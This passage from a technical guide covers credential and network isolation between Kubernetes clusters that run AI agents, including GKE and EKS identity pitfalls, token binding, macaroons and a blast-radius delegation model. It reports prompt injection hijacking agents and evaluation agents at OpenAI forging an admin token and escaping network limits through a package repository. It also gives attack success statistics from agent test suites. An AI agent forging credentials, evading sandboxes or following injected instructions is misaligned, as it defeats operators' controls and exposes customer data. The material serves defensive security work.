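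GKE places all the clusters in a project in one workload identity pool, and access rules normally identify a service account by its pool, namespace and account name. Accounts with the same namespace and name therefore share an identity across clusters, which Google documents as "identity sameness". In its example, clusters A and B both run a program under the same account in a namespace called "backend", and the access system does not distinguish between them. If an untrusted team owns a third cluster in the pool, it can create that namespace and account and get the same access. Google concludes that a customer must be able to trust every cluster in the pool.

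The company's sturdiest fix for its rule is to put the payments cluster in its own project, which gives it a separate pool. If the clusters have to stay in one project, the administrator can add a condition that limits access to a named cluster. *Solving the Workload Identity sameness with IAM Conditions*, a post on Google's developer forum, takes this approach. The administrator can also write a rule using GKE's identifier for all the pods in one cluster. This keeps research agents out, but it admits every program in the payments cluster, including those that don't need the database.

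Google also suggests using different namespace names in each cluster. This prevents accidents, but an intruder who can create namespaces in the research cluster can copy a name used in another cluster. Google therefore advises customers to let only trusted people create namespaces and service accounts. An agent with permission to create them should count as having access to everything in the pool.

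Clusters in separate projects can still share a pool. Google lets customers manage clusters from several projects together as a fleet, and by default every cluster in a fleet uses the pool of the fleet's host project. According to Google Cloud's *About fleet Workload Identity Federation*, fleets deliberately treat objects with the same name and namespace as the same thing in every cluster. This is convenient for a company that runs several copies of one application, but it can undo the separation a company wanted when it put research and payments in different projects.

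Google Cloud's *Reduce identity sameness risks in multi-tenant fleets* describes a cluster that never joined a fleet but shares the fleet's workload identity pool, and therefore its access, because it runs in the fleet's host project. Google suggests giving the fleet's clusters a separate pool or using a host project that runs no clusters.

### A faulty rule on EKS

A similar mistake is possible with EKS Pod Identity. Suppose the research and payments agents share one AWS role that permits reading stored files, and the company uses session tags to control which files each may read. The rule on the payments files allows access if the namespace is "agents" and the service account is "worker". Research pods have the same values for both tags, so they can read the payments files too.

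The corrected rule allows access if the namespace is "agents", the service account is "worker" and the cluster identifier is that of the payments cluster. AWS recommends checking all three because service account names are unique only within a namespace, and namespace names only within a cluster.

AWS's *Create IAM role with trust policy required by EKS Pod Identity* (2026) gives a looser sample policy that checks only the namespace and service account, though it mentions that a trust policy can also restrict a role to certain clusters. Copying the sample does not by itself open the role to every cluster, because someone with permission to assign the role must still do so in each one. But if an administrator makes the same assignment in two clusters, the sample policy allows the role to be used from either.

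An AWS example matches files to a cluster by the cluster's name, but two EKS clusters can have the same name. The full cluster identifier is the safer tag to use because it also includes the region and the AWS account.

Rules based on tags also depend on who can set the tags. AWS customers can add their own tags to a role, and access rules treat these the same way as session tags. If a custom tag conflicts with one from Pod Identity, the Pod Identity tag takes precedence, so an agent cannot use a custom tag to hide its real cluster. But when someone uses a role outside Pod Identity, there is no Pod Identity tag to override a false one. Someone with permission to tag roles could therefore use a false tag to gain access to the payments files.

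Administrators who use a session policy to narrow a role's permissions for a particular pod must turn off session tags, according to AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity*. Without those tags, the corrected rule would refuse the payments agents too, and an administrator in a hurry might restore access by deleting the cluster check.

### Shared signing keys and issuer names

Separate issuers protect clusters only if they really are separate, and they may not be in clusters that a company runs itself. Issuer names often coincide because many clusters keep the same generic internal name by default. Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Issuer* lists one such name as its default and advises customers to keep it unless told otherwise. Alibaba Cloud has a similar default. If clusters with the same issuer name have different signing keys, each API server still rejects the others' tokens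 because the signatures do not verify.

Suppose an administrator builds the payments cluster by copying the research cluster's configuration, including its signing key. A research token's signature and issuer would then be valid in the payments cluster. Its audience would probably be valid too, because Kubernetes uses the issuer name as the API server's default audience.

The payments API server still refuses the research token, because it looks up the pod that the token names and finds no pod with that identifier. But a cloud provider that checks only the signature and fields does not do this lookup, so if its rule accepts "worker" in "agents" from the token's issuer, it cannot distinguish the research token from a payments one. An intruder who takes the signing key from the research control plane can also defeat the API server's lookup by creating a token that names a real payments pod.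 Anyone who sees one of that pod's tokens can read its identifier.

Each cluster needs its own key and its own issuer name. If only the issuer names were changed, services outside the research cluster would reject its ordinary tokens, provided that every service checks the issuer, but anyone with the shared key could still create a token with either name.

Clusters that start with different signing keys may not stay separate. An API server can be configured with several public keys and issuer names, and it accepts tokens that match any of them. Operators need this flexibility when they replace a key or rename an issuer. But if they use it to ease a migration between two clusters and don't remove the old entries afterward, one cluster will keep accepting the other's tokens. Kubernetes has had stable support for an external signer since version 1.36, so a company can keep the signing key outside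 the control plane. That can make the key harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the API server may still be able to request tokens from the signer.

### What short lifetimes limit

An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but a thief can extend their access by exchanging it for another credential before it expires. If a thief copies the report-writing agent's token and exchanges it at 10:59 for a temporary credential that lasts one hour, the new credential will work until 11:59. The sample EKS token that AWS publishes lasts 24 hours. A thief could exchange a token like that repeatedly and keep access for almost 25 hours, even if no single cloud credential lasts longer than an hour.

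In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends checking what is stored beside a short-lived token. If the agent's environment also holds a refresh token, which programs use to get new access tokens, he calls it "a long-lived secret by another name". He would prefer to tie each token to the machine or container that requested it, so a copy is useless elsewhere.

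A short lifetime does little against an intruder who is still inside. The kubelet delivers a new token to the pod before the old one expires, and the intruder can read that one too. In METR's March 2026 incident, the attacker asked an agent for its key. If the key had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to ask again, and could have done so because the login page was disabled for weeks. An intruder can also do serious damage within an hour, since an agent as fast as the one that attacked Perplexity might copy a customer database in much less time.

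Signing keys also need to expire, because a thief who has one can write any expiry into a new token. EKS replaces its private signing keys every seven days, but AWS keeps each old public key until it expires, so tokens signed with a stolen private key could remain valid for some time after the replacement. SPIRE's signing keys last days rather than years, so according to SPIFFE, no individual key matters for long. This works well against the theft of one key, but it does not help if an intruder controls the server that creates the keys, because the intruder can use each new one.

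Expiry also does not undo what an intruder has already done with a token. If an intruder uses a research agent's token to open a shared secret store at 10:05 and copies a permanent key for cluster D, that key still works after the token expires at 11:00.

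## Making resources reject another cluster's credentials

Giving each cluster its own credentials achieves little unless other clusters' resources reject them. Suppose hidden text has again led a research agent to try to read the payments cluster's customer database. The agent has a genuine token from the research cluster's issuer, and the database accepts requests over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. Several pieces of software check each request before the database returns any data, and each check stops a different kind of misuse.

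### The checks in order

A token verifier first checks the token's signature against the public key of the issuer named in the token. The verifier may be a library inside the database service or a gateway in front of it. Without this check, anyone could write a token that claims any identity. In June 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI exploited such a flaw in a package repository. According to OpenAI, an agent submitted a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and the repository returned a refreshed token with a valid signature.

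The research agent's token is genuine, so it passes the signature check if the verifier holds public keys for both clusters. It then fails the issuer check, because the database should accept only tokens from the payments cluster's issuer. If the verifier skipped this check, a research account could pass for a payments account with the same name.

The verifier has to connect these two checks. If it tries every key it holds and then reads the issuer field separately, an intruder with the research signing key can sign a token that names the payments issuer, and the token will pass. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires that a key made for one segment of a system be unusable in any other. In the guide's example, a cloud provider's commercial signing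 key should not be valid for its government customers.

An intruder in the research cluster might instead present a payments token stolen from a package repository that both clusters use, after a payments agent sent it there. The token's signature and issuer are correct, but the database's verifier rejects it because its audience is the repository. Without the audience check, the database would accept the token.

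The verifier also compares the token's start and expiry times with its own clock. If it didn't, a token in a year-old log file would still work. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour.

A check that the sender holds a particular private key can still stop an intruder who has a current payments token meant for the database. Either the software that sets up the encrypted connection or the token verifier performs this check. Without it, the token is an ordinary bearer credential, so the intruder's copy works.

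A policy engine, or the database's own permission system, then checks whether the account is allowed to perform the requested operation. An agent that matches invoices needs to read customer records but not delete them. If nothing checks permissions, every program with a valid payments token has full control of the database. If the company uses a central issuer, this step also has to compare the cluster label.

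The policy engine can also check the address or private network from which a request arrived. Without this check, a copied bearer token works from anywhere that can connect to the database.

An intruder can defeat all these checks at once by finding a way around them. Suppose a gateway checks every token and then logs in to the database with one powerful account. An intruder who finds that account's password and can connect to the database directly bypasses the gateway. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise services to evaluate tokens at the lowest level of use, which can mean the data itself.

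### Tokens bound to a certificate

When a program opens an HTTPS connection, usually only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. *RFC 8705* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) uses this exchange to create sender-constrained tokens.

The payments agent connects to the issuer over mutual TLS and requests a token. The issuer hashes the agent's certificate, producing a short fingerprint that no other certificate can feasibly match, and writes the hash into the token. The agent then connects to the database with the same certificate. The database hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, the database must refuse the request.

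An intruder in the research cluster who has copied only the token cannot use it. The intruder's own certificate has the wrong fingerprint, and the intruder cannot complete the opening exchange with the payments agent's certificate without that agent's private key.

In this design, the database does not need to check who issued the certificate, and the agent can even make its own. The certificate shows only that the sender is the party that obtained the token. Even with certificate binding, the database must therefore still check the token's issuer to establish which cluster the token came from.

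Operators have to choose in advance which services will require mutual TLS, because the connection is set up before the token arrives. They also have to plan for renewals, because a token stops working when the agent replaces its certificate. An agent whose certificate lasts an hour needs new tokens at least every hour.

Many companies end encrypted connections at a load balancer, which distributes requests among several servers. The database then doesn't receive the client's certificate directly and depends on the load balancer to pass on its details. Campbell and colleagues let the operator choose how to pass them on. If the load balancer puts the details in an ordinary request header, and the research cluster can also connect to the database directly, an intruder there could forge the header.

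### Signed proofs for individual requests

*RFC 9449* defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. The payments agent creates a key pair and signs a proof when it asks for a token. The issuer links the token to the agent's public key, usually by including the key's fingerprint in the token. The agent then signs a new proof for every request to the database.

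| Part of the proof | What the database checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | It matches the fingerprint in the token and verifies the proof's signature | Use of the token with a different key |
| Request method and address | They match the current request | Reuse for another type of request or at another address |
| Creation time | It is recent, preferably within seconds or minutes | Reuse long afterwards |
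| Unique identifier | The database has not seen it before | A second use within the permitted time |
| Hash of the token | It matches the token in the request | Use of the proof with another token |
| Nonce, an optional value supplied by the database | It matches a recent value | Use of proofs prepared far in advance |

The nonce matters if an intruder controls an agent briefly. In that time the intruder can sign proofs with future dates, copy them along with the token, and use them after losing access to the agent. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and uses them later on another machine. The proofs stop working when the token expires, because each contains that token's hash. A nonce can make the proofs useless much sooner, because the intruder cannot predict the next value the database will require.

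Checking unique identifiers can be difficult when several servers share one address. If they don't share a list of used identifiers, an intruder who captures a proof may be able to use it once at each server.

A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. When a payments agent asks a service to prepare a transfer, the amount is usually in the body, so an intruder who can alter the request in transit could change the amount without invalidating the proof. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this, so any point where that connection ends needs protection.

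A service that does not support DPoP would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Services that support both kinds of token must reject a DPoP token sent without its proof. A company that introduces DPoP gradually is therefore protected only at the services it has upgraded. An issuer may also return an unbound token to an agent that sent a proof, so the agent has to check the token's type.

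Neither method protects the step before the token is issued. Suppose the company runs a token service that exchanges Kubernetes service account tokens, which are bearer credentials, for sender-constrained ones. An intruder who copies a payments agent's Kubernetes token could create a new key pair, get a token bound to it, and produce valid proofs from then on. The token service needs stronger evidence of the agent's identity, such as a certificate whose private key the intruder does not have.

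Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a system that uses both methods. An agent connects to Google's Agent Gateway over mutual TLS, with a token bound to its certificate. Because that connection terminates at the gateway, the gateway supplies a DPoP proof for the request it forwards to Google's services. Google then checks that the same private key signed this proof and an earlier one, made when the agent received its identity. The agent does not have to manage the DPoP key, but anyone who controlled the gateway might be able to obtain proofs for the agents behind it.

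Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* claims that certificate-bound tokens cannot be replayed outside the environment where the agent runs. The design is meant to ensure this, but a product description doesn't show that it does. Google binds tokens by default for agents behind the gateway, and customers can turn this off, for instance to let agents share tokens. On Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, agents normally authenticate to one another with tokens that are restricted by audience but not bound to a key, although bound tokens are available, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*.

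### Rules about where a request comes from

A cloud access rule can require that requests using the payments credential come from the payments cluster's network. The provider compares the request's source address with a permitted range or, if the cluster uses a private connection, identifies the network the request came from. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes access checks for agents that use IP address, location and device state.

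These rules work with ordinary bearer credentials and require no change to the agent. They would have helped in METR's March 2026 incident, in which an attacker got an API key from an agent and ran up a large bill. If the model provider had accepted the key only from the researcher's machine, the attacker would have had to send every request through that machine. The attacker could still have done that while the login page was disabled, but shutting down the machine would have ended the theft.

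However, a source address may not identify one cluster. Companies often send traffic from several clusters through one outbound gateway, which gives every request the same public address. A rule that permits this address blocks requests from other addresses, but still allows a payments token to be used from the research cluster. To separate the clusters, the company must give them different outbound addresses or use private connections that the provider can tell apart. Location is even less precise, because both clusters may run in the same data centre.

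An intruder can also relay requests through the permitted network. If a program in the payments cluster fetches any address it is given and passes on the caller's headers, an intruder in the research cluster could send it a copied payments token and the database's address. The database would then receive the request from the permitted network.

### Keeping the credential out of the agent

A proxy can keep credentials out of the agent. The agent sends its request without a credential for the destination. The proxy verifies which agent sent it, obtains a short-lived credential for that request, adds it and forwards the request. In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker recommends this arrangement and says a proxy is the only way to keep a key out of the agent when a service accepts only permanent keys.

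The proxy needs to restrict each credential to approved destinations. Otherwise, hidden instructions could make the agent send a request to an attacker's address, and the proxy would send the customer database's credential there. The proxy also needs to limit what each agent may request, since a hijacked agent can misuse the proxy's authority without seeing the credential.

If one proxy serves both clusters, an intruder who takes it over can use the credentials of both. Separate proxies avoid this, as long as each can fetch only its own cluster's credentials.

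The proxy should also run somewhere the agent's machine cannot control. Thakker warns that storing credentials in a vault on the same host as the agent only moves them. Secrets in a neighbouring container, as on the *Agyn* platform, are also exposed if an intruder takes over the node.

### How the controls handle four kinds of misuse

The table shows what happens to a payments token whose audience is the customer database. In the first two cases, someone has copied the token without taking over the payments agent.

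| Control | Token copied outside the organisation | Token copied into another cluster | Intruder using the token where it belongs | Stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate issuer for each cluster | No effect | No effect | No effect | Confines forged tokens to the key's own cluster |
| Audience check | Confines the token to the database | Confines the token to the database | Confines the token to the database | No effect |
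| Short lifetime | Limits how long the copy works | Limits how long the copy works | Little effect, because new tokens keep arriving | No effect |
| Proof of the sender's key | Stops use without the private key | Stops use without the private key | Little effect | No effect |
| Network-origin rule | Stops direct use | Stops direct use if the clusters have distinct origins | No effect | Stops direct use from other networks |
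| Credential-attaching proxy | Leaves no token in the agent to copy | Leaves no token in the agent to copy | Little effect, because the intruder can use the proxy | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Little effect if the thief can name a more powerful account |
| Network separation | Stops it if the database has no public address | Stops it if no route connects the clusters | No effect on permitted routes | Stops use where no route exists |

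Separate issuers stop research agents from using their own tokens at the database, but they don't stop someone from using a copied payments token, because the payments issuer signed it. A company that has tested only whether one cluster rejects another's ordinary tokens still doesn't know what will happen when an intruder steals a token and uses it from another cluster.

Proof that the sender holds the key does little against a compromised payments agent, because the request still comes from the right sender. If hidden instructions redirect the agent, its own software makes the request and signs the proof as usual. The database receives a valid token and a valid proof, and neither shows why the agent requested the data.

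An intruder who can run code in the agent's container may be able to copy the private key along with the token. Keeping the key in hardware that will not export it prevents copying, but the intruder can still use the hardware to sign. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker in this position can create new proofs while the client is online and use them in requests sent from another device.

Hardware-held keys help once the company removes the intruder. A stolen bearer token works until it expires or the company revokes it, but a token bound to a hardware key is useless to an intruder who can no longer get signatures from that key. This advantage is smaller if the database does not require nonces, because the intruder may have prepared proofs in advance. While the intruder remains inside, narrow permissions protect the data more than proof of the sender's key does.

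A stolen signing key defeats most of the checks because the thief can set every field in a forged token. The thief can name a powerful account, select the database as the audience, and bind the token to their own key. Certificate binding does not help if the database accepts certificates from any source. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo warns that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with.

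Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft would require hardware protection for signing keys in all but low-risk federal systems. It also recommends replacing keys at least every 30 days if a provider uses them for several customers, every three months if they serve only one, and every year in an organisation's own system. A thief could do a lot of damage within any of these periods, so the company also needs an emergency procedure. It can make services reject tokens signed with a stolen key by removing the key's public half from the list they trust. This also invalidates legitimate tokens signed with that key, so agents need new ones immediately.

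### Separating the networks

Network separation restricts which connections are possible. A firewall between the research and payments clusters can block every connection except those the company has listed. With an origin rule, the request still reaches the service, which must then refuse it.

The firewall and the database's credential check protect against different mistakes. Suppose an update to the customer database accidentally turns off its authentication. A research agent could then read the records without a credential if it could connect to the database, but the firewall blocks the connection. Now suppose an engineer opens a route between the clusters for a migration and forgets to close it. The research agent can then connect, but the database rejects its token.

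Suppose the chance in a given year is 4 percent that the database starts accepting research agents and 5 percent that someone opens a route to it. If these failures are independent, the chance of both happening that year is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2 percent. But if one administrator's credential can change both settings and has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing both protections rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.998, or about 1.2 percent. In this invented example, the shared credential makes losing both protections about six times as likely.

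Kubernetes network rules are not enough on their own, because they are stored in the cluster and an intruder with administrative access to its control plane can change them. A firewall outside the cluster, managed through a separate account, can still block connections that the changed rules would allow. Thakker similarly recommends putting an agent's network rules in the firewall, so that they hold even if the agent gets around its own command policy.

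Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, argues for eliminating unnecessary network paths so that an intruder who hijacks a valid identity still cannot move to other systems. Abrams works for Akamai, which sells software for this purpose. He also recommends tying network rules to each program's cryptographic identity instead of its IP address. That makes the rules more precise, but if the firewall and the database trust the same issuer, someone who steals the issuer's signing key may be able to get past both.

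Separation cannot block a route that a cluster needs for its work. If the research agents may send requests to a public website, they can leak the market reports by putting pieces of them in a web address. If both clusters can use the same package repository, a flaw in it may let an intruder cross from one cluster to the other. OpenAI found that its evaluation agents, which were denied direct internet access, reached the internet through a package repository they were allowed to use.

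OpenAI's plan for its research systems after the Hugging Face intrusion includes two layers of network isolation for high-risk or untrusted workloads. One is at the sandbox, which will be based on a virtual machine, and the other is in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and disables the controls there, the cluster's controls should still limit where it can connect. OpenAI also plans to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

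OpenAI aims for even the compromise of an entire cluster to leave "minimal, if any, paths outward". Its description of this goal is not evidence that the layers will withstand an attack. OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments. Those tests will need to include the services that both layers allow agents to reach, because a flaw in one of those services could let an agent through both layers. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace such services.

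## Letting clusters work together without sharing credentials

Credential checks and firewalls can separate two clusters completely, but companies usually need some of their clusters to exchange data. Suppose agents in the research cluster need sales.csv, one of 100 files stored in a separate data cluster. The file changes daily, so a one-time copy would soon be out of date. The agents should be able to read this file and nothing else in the store.

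Copying the data cluster's key into the research cluster is the quickest solution, but it lets an intruder who takes over the research cluster open all 100 files and use any credentials saved in them. If the key also permits writing, the intruder can change the files. The company could instead let the research agents exchange their own token for one with narrow permissions, give them a credential whose permissions nobody can expand, or have a broker fetch the file for them.

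### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to exchange one token for another. In the example, the data cluster runs a token service that recognises the research cluster's issuer. A research agent sends the service its own token, names the file store and requests permission to read sales.csv. The service verifies the token, checks its rules for that agent and returns a new token, which the agent presents to the store. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

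The research agent starts with a token that the file store rejects. This matters because exchanging a token does not cancel it. If the company gave the agent a broad data-cluster token to exchange for a narrow one, an intruder could skip the exchange and use the broad token.

The standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It defines the request and the response, and leaves the trust model to whoever runs the service. A careless rule in the token service could therefore let an agent exchange a research token for one that gives access to all 100 files. The file store also has to support permissions for single files, since the token service cannot issue a permission that the store does not recognise. A request that names several services and several permissions asks for every permission at every service. An agent that needs to read from the data store and write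 to its own report store should make two requests, or it will also request write access to the data store.

The token service should authenticate the program making the request. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The standard also doesn't link the new token to the old one, so revoking an agent's research token may leave its data token working until it expires. That is a small problem with a 60-second lifetime but would be a large one with 24 hours.

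The new token can identify the agent in two ways. With impersonation, the agent gets a token in the name of a data-cluster account, and the store cannot distinguish the agent from the account. With delegation, the token names the account and, in an extra field, the research agent acting for it. If that agent passes the work to a second agent, the service can record both agents' names in the next token. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, objects that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but this is true only if the service omits the earlier names. A more serious limitation is that the store must ignore earlier names when it decides whether to grant access, so the token service has to enforce any rule against requests that have passed through a particular cluster.

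### Credentials that a holder can only restrict

With token exchange, an agent must contact the token service each time it passes on part of its access. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a key and a message into a short value. Without the key, nobody can feasibly calculate the value for a new message, and the value does not reveal the key.

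Suppose an agent in the data cluster holds a macaroon for the whole file store. It adds three restrictions before passing the macaroon to the research agent. For each one, it uses the current signature s as the key and calculates a new signature:

s′ = HMAC(s, restriction)

The new signature replaces the old one. The first signature comes from a root key, k, that only the file store knows.

| Step | Text in the macaroon | Signature |
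|---|---|---|
| The store creates the macaroon | A random identifier | s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier) |
| The data agent limits it to one file | file = sales.csv | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "file = sales.csv") |
| The data agent limits it to reading | operation = read | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") |
| The data agent adds an expiry time | time before 11:00 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before 11:00") |

The research agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. It sends all of this to the store with its request. The store uses the identifier to find k, recalculates the signatures in order and compares the last one with s₃. It then checks that the request meets every restriction. A request for customers.csv fails because it doesn't meet the file restriction.

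Suppose an intruder in the research cluster deletes the expiry time. The store recalculates the chain from the two remaining restrictions and gets s₂, which does not match the s₃ that the intruder sent. The intruder would need s₂ to make the shortened macaroon valid, but s₂ was the key used to calculate s₃, and HMAC does not reveal its key. Changing the time to 23:00 fails for the same reason. The intruder can add "time before 23:00" as a fourth restriction and calculate a valid signature, but this does not extend access because the store enforces both times.

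This protection depends on keeping the broader versions of the macaroon out of the research cluster. The version with two restrictions contains s₂, so anyone who finds it in a log can use it with no expiry time. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so a thief who copies the final version can read sales.csv until 11:00. The data agent can reduce this risk by adding a restriction that requires either a particular network address or a message signed with the research agent's private key.

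Restrictions can also require approval from another service. Suppose the company wants its approval service to confirm that the research project is still running. The data agent chooses a new random key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the restriction, one for the file store and one for the approval service. The research agent sends the second copy to the approval service, which checks the project and uses the key to sign a short-lived macaroon of its own. The file store can verify this approval with its copy of the key. To end the research agent's access, the company only has to tell the approval service to stop issuing approvals.

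Whoever writes a restriction cannot anticipate every change to the store. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only service that later adds a delete operation, and suggest refusing the new operation to all existing macaroons. Those macaroons may not mention operations at all, because reading was the only one when they were issued, and could otherwise permit deletion.

A service needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and that key also lets its holder forge one. This is not a problem in the example, because the file store both creates and checks the macaroon. If ten clusters had to verify the same macaroons, each would need the root key, and an intruder in any of them could forge access to the other nine. Credentials based on public-key signatures avoid this, but they are slower. On Birgisson and colleagues' test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature using RSA, a common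 public-key method, took 458 microseconds. In a presentation on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, but also shows how they can work with OAuth tokens.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies macaroons to groups of agents. In the paper's own tests, restricting a macaroon was 30 times faster than exchanging a token and required about half as many network calls. The saving applies only to delegation, because services in this design still contact a central identity service to verify each macaroon. The main threat model assumes that the language model may be misled but that the agents' code is not malicious, so it doesn't cover an intruder who controls a whole cluster.

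*AgentCap* (2026) instead uses chains of signed delegations. Its verifier checks every link for revocation each time it validates a chain, so revoking the data agent's authority also invalidates any authority that agent delegated to the research cluster.

### The Bounded Agents model

Muruaga takes the idea that authority can only shrink and applies it to whole chains of agents. It also limits the damage each agent in the chain can do. A gateway outside the agents stores their permissions and checks every action. Each agent has a scope that lists the resources it may use, the actions it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions it may not perform. For example, the scope may prohibit reading a confidential file and then sending an external message.

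When an agent delegates work, the gateway compares the parent's scope with the scope of the delegate's role. The delegate gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and it is subject to every prohibition in either.

Each resource r also has a score, blast(r), from 0 to 1, for how much damage its misuse could cause. Each agent p has a ceiling, β_max(p), and the gateway records how much of the budget its chain has already used, β_consumed(p). Muruaga defines the agent's maximal blast radius as:

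BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

R(S(p)) means the resources in the agent's scope. The agent can open a resource only if the resource is in that scope and its score fits within the remaining budget.

Suppose the data agent's scope contains sales.csv (score 0.40), customer records (0.72), and a production database (0.88). Muruaga uses these scores as illustrations for similar resources. The agent's ceiling is 0.9 and its chain has used 0.1, so 0.8 remains, and its maximal blast radius contains the file and the records but not the database. It then delegates to a research agent whose role covers the file and the records. Muruaga's default gives a delegate 70 percent of its parent's ceiling, which is 0.63 here. After subtracting the 0.1 already used, the research agent has 0.53 left and can open only sales.csv.

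Muruaga's theorem is that a delegate's maximal blast radius never contains anything outside its parent's:

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof checks each part of the definition. The delegate's resources are a subset of the parent's because the gateway keeps only those in both scopes. The delegate's remaining budget is no larger than the parent's because its ceiling is no higher and everything the chain has already used counts against it. Any resource that passes both tests for the delegate therefore passes both for the parent, and the same argument applies at every further step. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves a similar result for permissions alone in one line. The mathematics is easy because the definitions already require authority to shrink, but building a system that satisfies them is difficult.

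The theorem assumes that the gateway narrows every scope and tracks the budget along the whole chain, and that a resource has the same score for every agent. It also assumes that an intruder cannot take over the gateway or forge signatures. Even then, the limit may not shrink, because a parent can pass on everything it has. When a parent divides work between several delegates that run at once, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires their budgets to add up to no more than the parent's remaining budget. Otherwise, the delegates could together exceed the parent's limit even if each stayed within its own.

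Muruaga tested the software on 99 delegation chains of two to eight steps. It allowed 23 and refused 76, all as expected. This shows the code followed the model in cases its designer had thought of. The larger experiments mostly tested the other rules, especially the ban on combining certain actions. To simulate a fully compromised model, Muruaga took 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

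| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data or settings, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data, InjecAgent, 544 cases | 100% | 0% |
| Causing direct harm, InjecAgent, 510 cases | 100% | 60.4% |

Most of the direct attacks in InjecAgent, another test suite, succeeded because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. The protection against data theft also depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 percent of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded. The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

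### A delegate with a second credential

Suppose the research agent has permission to read only sales.csv through the gateway, but finds a password for the customer database in an old configuration file. If it requests the database through the gateway, the gateway refuses because the database is outside the agent's scope. But if the agent can connect to the database directly, the gateway never receives the request, and the database accepts the password. The agent can then reach the customer database even though its maximal blast radius contains only sales.csv.

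The theorem is still true here, but it doesn't limit the damage, because it describes the authority that the parent delegated and the password came from somewhere else. Muruaga assumes that every tool call passes through the gateway. This holds only if the company blocks direct connections to the database or has the database accept only credentials that the gateway holds. Otherwise, the reach procedure gives a better estimate of the damage.

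A second credential can cause a similar problem even when it is legitimate. The research agent may have permission to read sales.csv in one session and to send external messages in another. The gateway checks combinations of actions within each session, and Muruaga found that an agent could get around the ban on combining them by reading in one session and sending in the next. Macaroons have the same limitation, since an agent can combine the access from every macaroon it collects. AOS treats any broader permission as a new grant from an independent authority, which has to consider what the agent can already do.

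A delegate can also get data without a credential if its parent copies the customer records into a message. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on data sharing between organisations, proposes letting data owners cap what any sub-agent may request. It concedes that the cap does not limit what a sub-agent can learn from its parent, and so does not provide confinement.

### The confused deputy

The research cluster could also get the file through an access broker, which has its own key to the data cluster's store. The research agent proves its identity to the broker and asks for sales.csv. The broker checks that the agent is allowed to have the file, reads it from the store and returns the contents. The research cluster never has a credential that the store accepts.

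However, an agent may be able to trick the broker into using its key for something else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes this problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging information.

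Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the system and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and someone would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a resource and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have passed one to the compiler.

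Suppose the broker's key opens all 100 files and a research agent asks for customers.csv. If the broker passes the name to the store without checking the agent's permission, the store accepts the broker's key and returns the customer records. A list of forbidden files has the weakness Hardy described, because the broker will hand over any sensitive file that nobody has added to it. A list of permitted files is safer, since the broker refuses requests for new files until someone approves them.

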